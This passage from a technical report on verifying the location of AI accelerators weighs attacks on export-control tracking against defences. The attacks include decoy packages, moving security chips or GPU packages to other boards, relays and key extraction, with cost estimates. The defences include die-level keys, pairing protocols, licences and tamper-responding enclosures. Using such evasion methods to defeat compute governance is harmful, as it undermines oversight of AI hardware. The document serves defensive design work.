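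If the two Blackwell dies have the same design, both probably have the circuits and fuses for an identity. Nvidia's attestation service reports one identifier per GPU, so the GPU may use only one die's identity. Either way, both dies compute, so an owner who leaves behind the die with the key loses half of the GPU. In this respect, Blackwell is safer than a package whose key is on an I/O die.

### Modules that pair a CPU with GPUs

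Some AI servers use modules that combine a CPU with one or more GPUs. Nvidia's Grace Hopper module has the CPU and GPU in separate packages, while AMD's MI300A has both in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD unveils Instinct MI300X GPU and MI300A APU*. Nvidia's later GB200 module has one CPU and two Blackwell GPUs, also in separate packages.

On the Nvidia modules, each GPU package presumably has its own identity key, as GPUs sold separately do, so a registry should have an entry for every GPU. A single entry for a GB200 module could remain valid after someone removed one of its two GPUs.

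The MI300A is harder to judge. It has three CPU dies in place of two of the MI300X's eight GPU computing dies, and its CPU and GPU dies all sit on the same four I/O dies. An identity on an I/O die would stay with the package, but its answer to the landmark server's challenge might not show whether the GPU dies work, because if they failed, the CPU dies might still run an ordinary operating system and pass the challenge on to it.

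### Could an owner leave the I/O dies behind?

Suppose a registered MI300X has its identity key on an I/O die, and its owner in Johor removes the eight computing dies, ships them to China and keeps the rest of the package as a decoy. The plan works only if the stripped package can still answer challenges and the computing dies can run in another package.

A package stripped of its computing dies might well still be able to answer an attestation request. In AMD's server processors, the security processor starts before the ordinary cores. AMD's designs also tolerate missing computing circuits, since AMD switches off two of the 40 computing units on each MI300X computing die so that it can use dies with defects. But a missing die is a much larger fault. The firmware might stop when a die fails to respond, or the signed measurements might reveal the change. A laboratory could test this cheaply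 by disabling the computing dies in a scrapped accelerator and requesting an attestation.

If the stripped package does answer, enrolling keys at the factory won't expose it as a decoy. The registry could catch the broken GPU in the earlier example because its key belonged to a different unit, but the decoy has the correct key because it is part of the registered unit.

If a package's computing dies have failed, it has no working dies to send abroad, so it is no more useful as a decoy than that broken GPU.

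Running the removed dies elsewhere is much harder. A computing die from an MI300X has no direct connection to a server or to memory, so it needs a new interposer, I/O dies and memory stacks. The table compares this work with what a repair workshop or a packaging plant can do.

| Step | Comparable work |
|---|---|
| Remove the whole package from its module | Board repair |
| Expose the dies without cracking them | Chip failure analysis |
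| Detach the computing dies from the I/O dies intact | No routine equivalent, because there is no solder to melt |
| Obtain working I/O dies without computing dies attached | Access to AMD's supply chain |
| Bond the computing dies to the new I/O dies | Advanced packaging plant |
| Attach the memory and mount everything on a new interposer | Advanced packaging plant |
| Solder the finished package to a module | Board repair |
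| Make the firmware accept the new combination | Firmware engineering, possibly with AMD's signing key |

Board repair is a poor guide to the middle steps because the contacts between dies can be much closer together than those on a board. A square grid with spacing *p* has 1/*p*² contacts per unit of area, so solder balls 1 millimetre apart give one contact per square millimetre. *UCIe 2.0 Specification* (Das Sharma) gives a spacing of 9 micrometres down to about 1 for a new standard for vertically joined dies. Even at 9 micrometres, there are about 12,300 contacts per square millimetre, so a computing die of 1 square centimetre could have more than a million. Dust or a slight misalignment could ruin many of them at once.

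If each die had a 90% chance of surviving both removal and bonding, which seems generous, all eight would survive in only 43% of packages. The smuggler could pool the surviving dies, but would still need a packaging plant and a supply of parts that AMD doesn't sell separately. A state with its own packaging industry might manage this, but moving complete accelerators and cloning or relaying their identities looks far more practical for a smuggling network.

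In an EPYC processor, the CPU dies lie beside the I/O die rather than on top of it, so an owner could separate them without breaking a hybrid bond. Cheaper EPYC models could also supply replacement I/O dies. This is another reason not to base an accelerator's identity on the server's main processor. With Blackwell, the loss of computing power is itself a deterrent. If a GPU costs $30,000 and the owner has to leave half of it in Johor, they would lose about $15,000, more than the $10,000 of extra earnings assumed in the earlier example. The half they take would also have to start without the other.

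An identity on the I/O die leaves another gap, because computing dies exist before anyone joins them to an I/O die. Someone could divert loose dies from a factory to a packaging plant in another country, and a registry that lists only finished accelerators would have no record of them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes physically tracking parts as unwieldy once a product combines dies from several suppliers.

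### How dies could authenticate one another

A manufacturer could make a stripped package fail the check by giving every computing die its own key. Let *s*₀ be the private key of the I/O die, *p*₀ its public key, and *s*₁ to *s*₈ the private keys of the eight computing dies. The check could work as follows:

1. The landmark server sends a fresh challenge *m* to the I/O die, which passes it to the computing dies.
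2. Each computing die *i* returns *σ*ᵢ = Sign(*s*ᵢ, *m* ‖ *p*₀).
3. The I/O die signs the challenge and all eight answers with *s*₀ and sends everything back.
4. The landmark server checks the nine signatures against the nine public keys that the manufacturer registered for that package.

The I/O die could not complete this check alone. The owner might forward the challenge to the computing dies in China, but the time this took would count towards the landmark server's limit. The I/O die could set a much stricter limit, because the computing dies are normally less than a few centimetres away. If it allowed 1 microsecond beyond their normal signing time, a computing die could be at most 100 metres away by fibre.

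This would detect missing dies without preventing them from running elsewhere. It would also require keys, certificates and registry entries for every computing die.

The closest work in industry concerns UCIe, an open standard for connecting dies from different companies. UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Tutorial* (2023) puts the main root of trust in an "anchor" die, which controls secure start-up and measures and attests the other dies. Each of the others has a smaller root of trust that manages its local keys and enforces security rules. Secret keys must not cross between dies unencrypted. The consortium was concerned about counterfeit dies and warned that opening a package exposes the connections between dies.

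An anchor's signed measurements could show that the other dies have loaded approved firmware but, as with the switch trays, not which individual dies they are. The 2023 slides mention local keys but don't require each die to have a unique, certified identity that a remote verifier can check.

Compliance with UCIe also does not guarantee that a package has these protections. The management features are optional in version 2.0, according to Das Sharma, which was released in August 2024 (UCIe Consortium, 2024). A package that uses them has a "management director", which discovers the dies, configures them and acts as the root of trust for managing them. Discovering and configuring a die does not in itself prove which individual die it is. Version 3.0, announced in August 2025, has better management features but remains compatible with older versions (UCIe Consortium, 2025). The MI300 series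 connects its dies with AMD's own Infinity Fabric, so a rule based on UCIe might not cover it.

Caliptra, the open root of trust described earlier, could supply the individual identities. A chip maker could put one Caliptra block in the anchor die to prove that die's identity and the firmware it reports. It could also put a block in each computing die to prove that die's identity. At a quarter of a square millimetre each, eight more blocks would take up only 2 square millimetres of silicon. Enrolling the dies at the factory and recording which ones went into each package would probably cost more than the silicon.

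Academic designs are mostly meant to protect a company that assembles dies from suppliers it doesn't trust. *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) proposes an active interposer, which contains working circuits as well as wiring. Untrusted dies communicate through the interposer, so its security circuits can control what passes between them. This protects the system from a malicious die, but it would give a tracking scheme little evidence that a particular computing die is present unless the interposer also checked a unique identity.

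Later designs do check identities, using multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs. *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, 2025) uses it to check a die's signature without revealing the signature to other suppliers or adding a separate security die. On five test systems, the additional circuits took up an average of 3.05% of the area. *AuthenTree* (2025) spreads the check across several dies, so that compromising one die isn't enough to get a forgery accepted. It reports an area overhead as low as 0.48% and a check time of less than a microsecond, which would barely affect a landmark server's distance estimate.

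*InterPUF* (2026) combines multiparty computation with physically unclonable functions and a reconfigurable interposer. It is meant to detect cloned, reused or substituted dies. Its possible adversaries include end users who reconfigure the package after buying it, which is closer to the problem of a dishonest owner. But it assumes that the parties checking the package follow the protocol, and it doesn't examine what a die does internally, so a die that could no longer compute might still pass.

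These designs confirm that the expected dies are together, but they report the result to the package or its assembler. To use one for tracking, a manufacturer would have to include the result in an answer to the landmark server's fresh challenge and sign that answer with a key in the registry. Otherwise, the owner's software could report that the check had succeeded after the computing dies had been removed.

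## What repair workshops show about moving dies and memory

Most smugglers appear unable to split a package into its dies, but moving a whole package from one board to another is much more routine. An industry of repair workshops in China does similar work on Nvidia GPUs, partly because Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted products there. These workshops provide the best public evidence of which parts people can move in practice.

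### Repairs of restricted GPUs in China

In July 2025, Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing advanced Nvidia chips. The report, which BNN Bloomberg published as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), relies mainly on two Shenzhen companies that mostly fix H100s. The United States banned H100 sales to China in 2022, before the product came out. Owning and repairing an H100 is legal in China, but the people Reuters interviewed asked to remain anonymous.

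One company's owners had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years and started on AI chips in late 2024. They said they repaired up to 500 a month, for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each. The other company had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them. It said it could handle up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of a GPU's original price, or $3,000 for a $30,000 GPU.

The work generally includes testing software, repairing fans, finding and fixing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. The larger company advertises a test room with space for 256 servers, where it checks repaired GPUs under conditions like those in a customer's data centre.

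These volumes are the companies' own claims, and "up to" describes their capacity or their best month. Together they total at most 8,400 repairs a year. The demand is plausible, since industry sources told Reuters that GPUs generally need repair after two to five years and that some in China had run around the clock for years. Nvidia called using restricted products without its support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but it has an interest in discouraging buyers. News Anyway's *China's Underground AI Network* (2026) also describes Shenzhen workshops that fix hundreds of chips a month, but it attributes this to unnamed Chinese reporters, so it adds little to the Reuters account.

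### Gaming GPUs on new boards

Gaming cards provide better evidence that workshops can move a GPU. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory in separate chips on the board around the GPU package. AI users want more, so Chinese factories rebuild the cards with 48 gigabytes. The original board has room for memory on only one side, so the factories have to move the GPU to a different board.

Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules turn Nvidia RTX 4090* describes one such conversion by VIK-on, a Russian technician. He moved the GPU and its 12 memory chips to a new board from China and doubled the memory with chips from defective cards. HotHardware's *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB* covers the same conversion.

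Judging by sale prices, moving a consumer GPU probably costs a factory less than $1,300 on top of the parts. The new board came in a kit that sells for about $142 in China, and buying the extra memory would bring the parts to $430. Converted cards typically sold there for about $3,320, compared with the RTX 4090's original list price of $1,599. After paying for the parts and a card at list price, a factory would have $1,291 left to cover labour, ruined cards and profit.

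The finished cards have reached customers. Another Russian YouTuber took one apart and found a new board with memory on both sides, according to Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration*. He linked the card to Peladin, a Chinese maker of small computers and graphics cards.

Factories also appear to convert the newer RTX 5090, whose gaming cards are too large for many servers. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a video, posted on the Chinese site Bilibili, of an automated production line that moves GPUs and memory to more compact boards. The video shows shelves of cards, but TechRadar inferred the "thousands" in its headline from this one video.

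Sellers on the shopping site Taobao openly offer rebuilt RTX 5090s for 29,000 yuan, or about $4,156, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s Blackwell gaming GPUs go through blower-style transformation*. They also offer server-style versions of cheaper cards, including an RTX 5060 Ti for about $100 more than the gaming version. An extra $100 would be very little for moving a GPU to another board, but some of these cards may just have a new cooler on the original board. The listings alone therefore can't show how many GPUs have been moved.

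Cards with extra memory have become common too. TweakTown's *RTX 4080 graphics cards with 32GB VRAM* reports that RTX 4080s with double their original memory sell second-hand for over 10,000 yuan, or about $1,480. It describes them as a market segment rather than one-off repairs. The sellers offer no factory warranty, and nobody knows how well the cards hold up under constant AI work.

### Four kinds of work, from easiest to hardest

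The table lists the operations in order of likely difficulty, starting with the easiest. Memory chips on a board come before the GPU package because they are smaller, have fewer connections and cost much less to ruin.

| Operation | Evidence from gaming cards | Evidence from data-centre GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a small component on the board | At volume | At volume, by the repair companies' own account |
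| Change memory chips on the board | At volume | Does not apply to the H100, whose memory is inside the package |
| Move the GPU package to another board | At volume, with one conversion documented in detail | No documented case |
| Replace a memory stack inside the package | Does not apply to these cards | Advertised, but no documented case |

"At volume" means that there is a regular trade, because no independent count exists for any of these operations.

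### Memory stacks inside the package

The H100's memory stacks don't hold its identity key, so replacing one would not affect a tracking check. But doing so would show that repair workshops can work inside a package, which matters for accelerators whose key may be on a different die from the computing circuits.

Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) explain in *Scaling the Memory Wall* why this is hard. A recent memory stack has more than 1,000 wires to the processor beside it, too close together for an ordinary circuit board, so the package needs an interposer. A workshop would have to restore all those connections without damaging the GPU or the other stacks.

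In December 2024, the United States restricted sales of separate memory stacks to China but still allowed sales of some chips that contained them. Patel and colleagues say that buyers in China exploited this by desoldering the stacks from GPU packages and reusing them. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) adds that several Taiwanese companies had reportedly attached the memory only loosely to very simple processors so that it would come off easily. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel and colleagues' report, has since judged that this trade is under control, because the companies' revenues have returned to normal.

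Removing memory from a package designed to be taken apart is much easier than replacing it in a working H100. The buyers also needed only the memory to survive, while a repairer has to preserve the processor too.

In *Datacenter GPU Repair*, Ensei offers to replace individual memory stacks on the H100 and the H200, a later version with more memory. Its repairs cost $2,000 to $8,000, with memory work at the upper end. The company is registered in Hong Kong and has its workshop in Japan. Its advertisement doesn't document a completed repair. Ensei calls the method "BGA rework", which normally refers to the solder balls between a package and its board, so it may be describing work on the whole package rather than on individual memory stacks. The company also offers to renew those solder balls, which would require taking the package off the board and putting it back. If Ensei can do this, it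 can already do most of what moving an H100 to another board would require.

The Reuters report also does not make clear what "memory repair" means. Tom's Hardware reports that repairers of gaming cards sometimes just switch off the faulty part of the memory, and mentions RTX 3090s that work with 20 gigabytes instead of 24. Patel and colleagues say memory faults are the leading cause of GPU failures in data centres, so there would be plenty of demand for a service that replaces the faulty memory.

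### Two directions of transplant

If a tracking scheme uses a key in a security chip on the accelerator's module, the owner can move that chip to a decoy in Johor and send the rest of the module to China, as described earlier. The owner can instead leave the module's board in Johor with the security chip still attached, and move the GPU package to another board in China.

| | Move the security chip | Move the GPU package |
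|---|---|---|
| What stays in Johor | The security chip, in a decoy | The original board and everything else on it |
| What the owner might ruin | A cheap security chip | The GPU |
| What the owner has to obtain | A decoy that can house the chip | Another board for the GPU |
| Where the key on the GPU die goes | China | China |

Factories that rebuild gaming cards already move GPU packages to new boards, for reasons unrelated to tracking. Everything stored in the GPU's fuses moves with it, while the labels, the board's own memory and any security chip stay on the old board. A key on the old board could then no longer be used to tell where the GPU was, even though nobody had attacked the key or tried to deceive a regulator.

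People have already used the abandoned boards in ordinary fraud, passing them off as complete cards. Tom's Hardware's *Seller gets scammed as eBay customer returns $4,000 RTX 5090* describes a buyer who returned a card without its GPU or memory. The seller noticed only after removing the cooler. Tom's Hardware's *German scammer dupes two different buyers into spending thousands* reports that a German fraudster sold two such cards for about $5,000 in total.

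Some counterfeiters put a fake or relabeled chip where the original GPU die should be. A well-known Chinese hardware dealer said he had bought an RTX 4090 with a plastic GPU die, according to TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* (2026). Thubron describes a card with what looked like an older GPU under false markings in *Repair shop discovers near-perfect fake RTX 4090 with laser-etched VRAM*. The technician who examined it did not notice the deception until he used a microscope.

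An inspector who checks only labels could make the same mistake with an accelerator. Like the replicas in the Super Micro case, these cards couldn't have signed a challenge. But a security chip on an H100 module starts before the GPU does, and it might still respond after someone has removed the GPU. If a regulator accepted that chip's signature as proof that the GPU was present, a board without one might pass inspection.

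Moving the GPU to a board from a scrapped module would also help if an H100 module can't start without a security chip. That board already has one, which would be enough unless the GPU checks for its original chip. Repair workshops are a natural source of such boards.

The owner would pay more for this than for moving a security chip. If *w* is the cost of the work, *B* the price of another board, *q* the probability of destroying the GPU and *P* the GPU's price, the cost per accelerator is

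*w* + *B* + *qP*.

Suppose the work costs $2,800, the highest price the larger Shenzhen company quoted for a repair. Suppose also that a board costs $2,000, a GPU costs $30,000 and diverting the GPU earns the smuggler an extra $10,000. Transplants are then profitable if they destroy fewer than about 17% of the GPUs. A smuggler might therefore accept a failure rate that would ruin a repair company's reputation. Nobody has published the actual rate for H100s, and moving a package may cost more than an average repair.

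### From gaming cards to data-centre modules

The workshops' success with gaming cards doesn't prove that they can move an H100 to another board. A factory that ruins 5% of its RTX 4090s loses an average of about $80 per card at list price, but the same failure rate would cost $1,500 per H100. Ready-made replacement boards exist for gaming cards, but none of these reports describes an H100 equivalent. A workshop would probably have to take boards from broken modules, which would limit how many GPUs it could move.

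Firmware might be another obstacle. VIK-on's converted card needed modified firmware to use its extra memory, and the H100 checks Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. Moving an H100 to an identical board might not require modified firmware, though, because the amount of memory would stay the same.

The repair figures are not evidence of transplants. A company can repair 500 GPUs a month by replacing fans and power components without taking any package off its board. Each customer then gets back the same GPU on the same board, with both identities intact. The Reuters report does not mention moving packages between boards or preserving an identity for a tracking check.

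There appears to be no public record of anyone using either kind of transplant on a data-centre accelerator to spoof a location check. That is only slightly reassuring, because few owners have had to pass such a check.

A regulator could learn more by paying a repair company to swap the GPU packages between two H100 modules. If both modules started, the regulator could have each GPU and security chip sign a challenge. Valid signatures from all four would show that an owner can separate a board-held key from its GPU without disabling either. If the modules failed to start, the regulator would have to find out whether the hardware had rejected the swap or the workshop had damaged them.

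## Binding a separate key holder to one computing die

If two H100 modules still worked after a workshop swapped their GPUs, nothing would tie either GPU to its original security chip. A manufacturer could change this in future accelerators with a binding, which makes the computing die and the part that holds the identity key depend on each other. A complete binding has two properties:

- The key holder answers a challenge only if its own die takes part.
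- The die computes only if its own key holder is present.

If the computing die or the security chip accepts any genuine counterpart, rather than only its own, a smuggler can buy a genuine one from a scrapped accelerator.

### What each property prevents

Suppose an owner in Johor transplants an accelerator's security chip to an empty shell there and sends the GPU to China.

If the key-holding chip needs the GPU to answer, but the GPU can run without the chip, the shell fails the next location check. The GPU works normally in China, but the registry receives no answer from it.

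If instead the GPU needs the chip to compute, but the chip responds without the GPU, the shell passes every check and the regulator suspects nothing. However, the GPU in China doesn't work.

Either property is therefore enough to defeat this transplant, but a manufacturer should still want both. If one has a flaw, the other still prevents the smuggler from having a valid answer and a working GPU at the same time.

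Neither property stops an owner from shipping the complete accelerator and passing checks with a relay or a copied identity key.

### A secret shared at the factory

The simplest binding uses a random secret *k* that the factory writes into both parts of one accelerator and nowhere else. Tag(*k*, *r*) is a short code for the number *r* that only someone who knows *k* can compute.

1. A landmark server's challenge reaches the key holder.
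2. The key holder sends the die a fresh random number *r*.
3. The die returns Tag(*k*, *r*).
4. The key holder computes the same code and signs the challenge only if the two match.

When the die starts, it tests the key holder in the same way, and doesn't run programs until it receives the right code. Because *r* is new each time, an owner can't replay a recorded code, as they could with a fixed secret.

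The key holder has to repeat the test for every challenge. If it tested the die only at start-up, an owner could keep the key holder running on a battery, remove the GPU and continue to pass location checks.

The main weakness is that both parts hold the same secret, *k*. An owner who extracts *k* from a cheap security chip can build a substitute security chip that starts the GPU in China, or a substitute die that passes the key holder's check in Johor. Someone at the factory could also copy *k*, just as they could copy a fused key that factory equipment installs.

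### Mutual authentication

Public keys avoid the shared secret. The SPDM attestation protocol also supports mutual authentication, in which both devices prove their identities. In outline:

1. The two parts exchange certificates and temporary public keys.
2. Each part signs a record of the exchange with its permanent private key, and the other checks the signature.
3. Both combine the temporary keys into a session secret, which protects their later messages.

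This proves that each part holds the private key for its certificate, but not that the two parts belong together. A GPU that accepts any certificate leading to Nvidia's root will also accept a security chip from a scrapped module. The factory therefore has to record each part's public key permanently in the other part, and each part has to reject any other key.

Strict pairing makes repairs harder, because a failed $5 security chip would leave a $30,000 GPU unusable. The manufacturer could sign a statement authorising a replacement, but a smuggler could try to obtain one by fraud or steal the signing key. A registry should receive a record of every new pairing.

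Giving the die and the key holder separate keys limits the damage if one key is extracted. An owner who copies the die's private key can imitate the die, but can't imitate the key holder to start the real die in China. Copying the key holder's identity key is still enough to defeat the location check, because the copy can be used without the die.

### A key that only one die can unwrap

A manufacturer can also store the identity key outside the die in encrypted form. The die derives an encryption key *w* from its fused secret, and the board stores

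*C* = Encrypt(*w*, *s*),

where *s* is the identity key. When a challenge arrives, the die decrypts *C* and signs. An owner can copy *C* into a thousand decoys, but none of them can use it. Even ordinary board memory, which can't protect a serial number from copying, could safely hold a key in this form.

The die now does the signing, so the identity can't be used without it. But the key is only as safe as the fused secret, and the die can still compute after someone erases *C*. To make the die depend on the other part, the manufacturer has to encrypt something the die needs.

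Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest using the accelerator's firmware or its tuning values to bind the key holder to the die. They note that with firmware, a smuggler would need only one decrypted copy to unlock every device, and a single dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Tuning values that differ for each die would avoid this problem, unless the smuggler learned how to measure them again.

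Apple already ships a similar binding. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a security processor inside the main chip of iPhones, iPads and recent Macs. Starting with the A12 generation of chips, Apple pairs this processor with a separate storage chip that has its own unique key and detects physical tampering. An encrypted and authenticated protocol between the two gives only the security processor access to the stored secrets. Older devices used simple rewritable memory, whose wiring kept other parts from accessing it.

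The storage chip holds random values that the device needs to unlock data protected by a passcode. It counts wrong guesses and erases the secrets protecting the data after too many. A thief can't move the chip to other equipment and guess there, because it accepts attempts only from its paired security processor. Apple generates each security processor's permanent secret on the processor, so neither Apple nor its suppliers can see or store it. An accelerator maker could generate its chips' secrets the same way to remove the doubts about factory equipment.

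Apple's example shows that pairing two chips is practical in very large numbers, but its pairing is designed to protect data. A thief who separates the chips loses access to the owner's files, but the main processor may still compute, and a smuggler would use it with their own data. An accelerator would also need its start-up or firmware to depend on the partner chip.

### Nested attestations

The landmark server can enforce part of the binding itself by requiring two signatures, one inside the other, much like the earlier scheme for several dies in one package. Let *s*_D and *s*_K be the private keys of the die and the key holder, *p*_K the key holder's public key and *m* the challenge:

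*σ*_D = Sign(*s*_D, *m* ‖ *p*_K)

*σ*_K = Sign(*s*_K, *m* ‖ *σ*_D)

The verifier checks both signatures against the pair of public keys in the registry. A key holder in an empty shell can't supply *σ*_D within the time limit.

The smuggler now needs to extract two keys. In the earlier invented examples, extracting a key from a security chip cost $5,000 and a fault attack on a GPU cost $600 per unit, so extracting both would cost $5,600, compared with $200 for moving an unbound security chip. However, this method only reveals that a die is missing and doesn't stop the die from computing in China.

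*Proof of Cloud* (2025) uses a related design to show customers that their protected virtual machine is running on a cloud provider's own hardware. The verifier compares software measurements from the server's TPM with those in the main processor's attestation, and the TPM's certificate connects them to the provider. Matching measurements would be too weak for tracking, because two servers running the same software produce the same measurements. Tracking requires signatures that identify the individual parts. TEE.fail's borrowed GPU attestation shows the risk of relying only on software to establish the connection.

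### Periodic permission to run

A licence can add the missing dependence. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe chips that operate only with a valid licence, an approach they call offline licensing. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) explains that the chip uses up the licence as it works, then slows down or switches off. A regulator with private key *s*_R could issue

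Sign(*s*_R, *p*_D ‖ *q* ‖ *j*),

where *p*_D identifies the die, *q* is the amount of work it may do and *j* is a number that prevents it from using the same licence twice.

CNAS mentions a smuggler who reportedly installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. The chips would have passed a single check at installation. If each new licence had required another location check, they would have stopped working some time after leaving Malaysia.

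How soon the chip stops working depends on the licence period. Petrie and Aarne use three months as an example, which is about 6% of an assumed four-year working life. A weekly licence would reduce this to 0.5%, but any interruption in the licensing service would quickly stop honest owners' machines too. The chip also needs a clock that the owner can't change. It could count its own operations instead of time, but then an owner could leave it idle in Johor and use the remaining operations in China.

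A licence is a message, so the owner can forward it anywhere. If a transplanted key holder can pass the location check alone, the owner can obtain licences in Johor and use them to keep the die running in China. The regulator should therefore issue a licence only after receiving a timed answer that includes the die's own signature. The nested signatures make it hard to obtain a licence without the die, and because the die needs a licence to run, the owner can't easily use it without passing the check.

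The table applies when the keys are unique, each part's partner is recorded, and the parts work correctly. In the last column, the owner leaves the key holder in Johor and connects it over a network to its die in China.

| Binding | Key holder moved to a shell | Key extracted from one part | Messages forwarded between the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared factory secret | Neither part works alone | The owner can imitate either part | Works unless the parts time each other |
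| Mutual authentication | Neither part works alone | A copied identity key passes the location check | Works unless the parts time each other |
| Encrypted identity key | The shell can't sign, but the die can compute | Fails if the owner extracts the die's secret | The landmark server's time limit exposes it |
| Nested attestations | The shell can't answer, but the die can compute | The owner still needs the other key | The landmark server's time limit exposes it |
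| Licence without the die's signature | The shell obtains licences for the die | A copied identity key obtains licences | Works, because a licence can arrive late |

### Timing the connection between the two parts

Pairing protocols verify which device is at the other end of a connection, but not how long the connection is. A GPU in China that uses a shared secret or mutual authentication could still perform its start-up test with its key holder in Johor. The landmark server wouldn't detect this because it doesn't time that test, so the GPU has to time it.

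The formula for distance also works at this scale. If the GPU accepts a reply within 10 microseconds, the key holder can be at most

*d* = *vT*/2 = 200,000 km/s × 0.00001 s / 2 = 1 km

away through fibre, or 1.5 kilometres at the speed of light in a vacuum. A genuine key holder is only centimetres away, so its signal travels for about a billionth of a second and nearly all of the 10 microseconds is available for producing the reply. The GPU needs an internal clock for this, because an owner who slowed its clock tenfold would turn 1 kilometre into 10.

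Security chips usually need far longer than 10 microseconds to sign, so the GPU and the key holder can time a quick exchange of bits instead of a signature, as suggested earlier for the landmark server. They first use a shared session secret to compute two lists of random-looking bits. The GPU then starts its clock and sends a random 0 or 1. The key holder returns the next bit from the first list for 0 and from the second list for 1, and discards the corresponding bit in the other list.

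A device beside the GPU could try to cheat by guessing the GPU's bit and asking the distant key holder in advance. Half the time it guesses correctly and has the right reply. The rest of the time it has to guess the reply, which is right half the time. It therefore passes each round with probability 3/4, but passes 64 rounds with probability

(3/4)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.00000001.

An ordinary TPM isn't built to exchange single bits this quickly, so the manufacturer would have to add a small circuit to both parts. That rules the method out for accelerators already in use.

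### Judging a TPM's distance from its signing time

For existing chips, the alternative is to time enough signatures to average out the variation. Fink, Sherman and colleagues tried this with an ordinary TPM in *Catching the Cuckoo* (2011). They were concerned that an attacker might take away a public computer, such as a cash machine, and leave an impostor that forwards challenges to the original. Unlike in Parno's version of the cuckoo attack, the user already knows the genuine TPM's public key.

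In one protocol, the user inserts a smart card, which requests a series of signed reports about the machine's software from the TPM. The TPM signs a reading of its clock at the start and end of the series. If the series took longer than usual, the card warns the user that the TPM may not be in that machine.

Fink and colleagues tested an STMicroelectronics TPM in a Dell desktop computer. A series of 200 reports took about 148.8 seconds, or 0.74 seconds each, which is 74,000 times the 10-microsecond limit. The total time was very consistent, however, and they calculated that within the main group of runs, a delay of 0.82 milliseconds over the whole series would be suspicious. An impostor would have to forward about 1.5 megabytes in that time, which requires a link of at least 14.8 gigabits per second. They concluded that the impostor would need a wired connection, which someone inspecting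 the machine could see.

That conclusion doesn't carry over to a data centre, where fast cables are common and network cards run at up to 800 gigabits per second. Distance is a better basis for the limit. Dividing 0.82 milliseconds over 200 exchanges allows about 4 microseconds each, enough for a round trip over about 400 metres of fibre. A slow security chip could in principle give a tight limit if its timing were regular enough.

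Several problems make this hard to achieve in practice:

- Some honest runs were 4 milliseconds slower than the main group, probably because of the computer's operating system. A verifier that rejected them would raise false alarms, which Fink and colleagues considered likely. Accepting them would add 2 kilometres to the bound.
- The timings between the computer and the smart cards fell into two groups 0.6 seconds apart. If a verifier had to allow for that difference, the bound would grow by 300 kilometres.
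- The protocol assumes that the TPM's clock is reliable. A change of only 0.001% in its speed, perhaps from a change in temperature, would shift the total by 1.5 milliseconds, almost twice the limit.
- Each check occupies the TPM for two and a half minutes.

Fink and colleagues measured the TPM and the smart cards in separate experiments, and tested neither the complete path nor a real relay. Their work supports the idea that repeated signatures can reveal added delay, but not a rule that a TPM must be within 400 metres of a GPU. The slower the chip signs, the smaller the percentage variation in signing time that can hide a useful distance. At 0.74 seconds per signature, a 0.1% variation that repetition didn't remove would correspond to 74 kilometres.

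### Enclosing the accelerator and key holder together

A manufacturer can also bind the parts physically by sealing them in an enclosure that reacts when someone opens it. The best-developed proposal is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) set out an early version, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea more fully. One enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a secure "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and the outside world. This processor can sign statements about the chip, including its approximate location, and can stop the chip if it breaks agreed rules.

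The enclosure erases the secrets in both chips, including the signing key, if someone opens it, so an owner can't move the key holder to a decoy. Erasure alone doesn't disable the AI chip, so Petrie and colleagues add an optional response that permanently disables it, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. The enclosure has both properties of a complete binding only with that option. They would keep the tamper sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger this response over a network.

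A fine conductive mesh in the enclosure's walls can detect an opening if sensors monitor its electrical properties. The sensors need a battery, because the owner can switch off the power before drilling. Petrie and Aarne discuss turning the mesh into a physically unclonable function, so that the enclosure derives its key from the undamaged wall. Breaking the wall then changes the key even without a battery. But deriving the key can take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds.

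The enclosure also has to let heat out. A recent accelerator produces up to 1,200 watts, and openings for air or coolant could let in an attacker's tools. Existing tamper-responding products, such as IBM's cryptographic processors, are a useful precedent, but they don't have to handle the heat and form of an AI accelerator.

### Retrofit time and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne estimate that building FlexHEG into new accelerators would take 1 to 4 years of design and production, and that older accelerators would remain useful for cutting-edge AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. Adding the parts to existing accelerators could be faster. They think an enclosure that shows evidence of tampering, but doesn't destroy anything in response, could be produced in 1 to 3 years. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version of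 FlexHEG could be designed and tested in less than two years and then retrofitted.

These are forecasts, and there is little public evidence of progress. A FlexHEG prototype existed by April 2025, but Petrie and Aarne describe a device that measures an accelerator's power use rather than an enclosure that protects its identity key. In a recruitment post by jonathan h, the company TamperSec claims to develop enclosures that stop attackers from disabling governance functions on AI chips. In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* still listed tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators among proposed solutions. There appears to be no published test of an enclosure that destroys or disables a working data-centre GPU when someone opens it.

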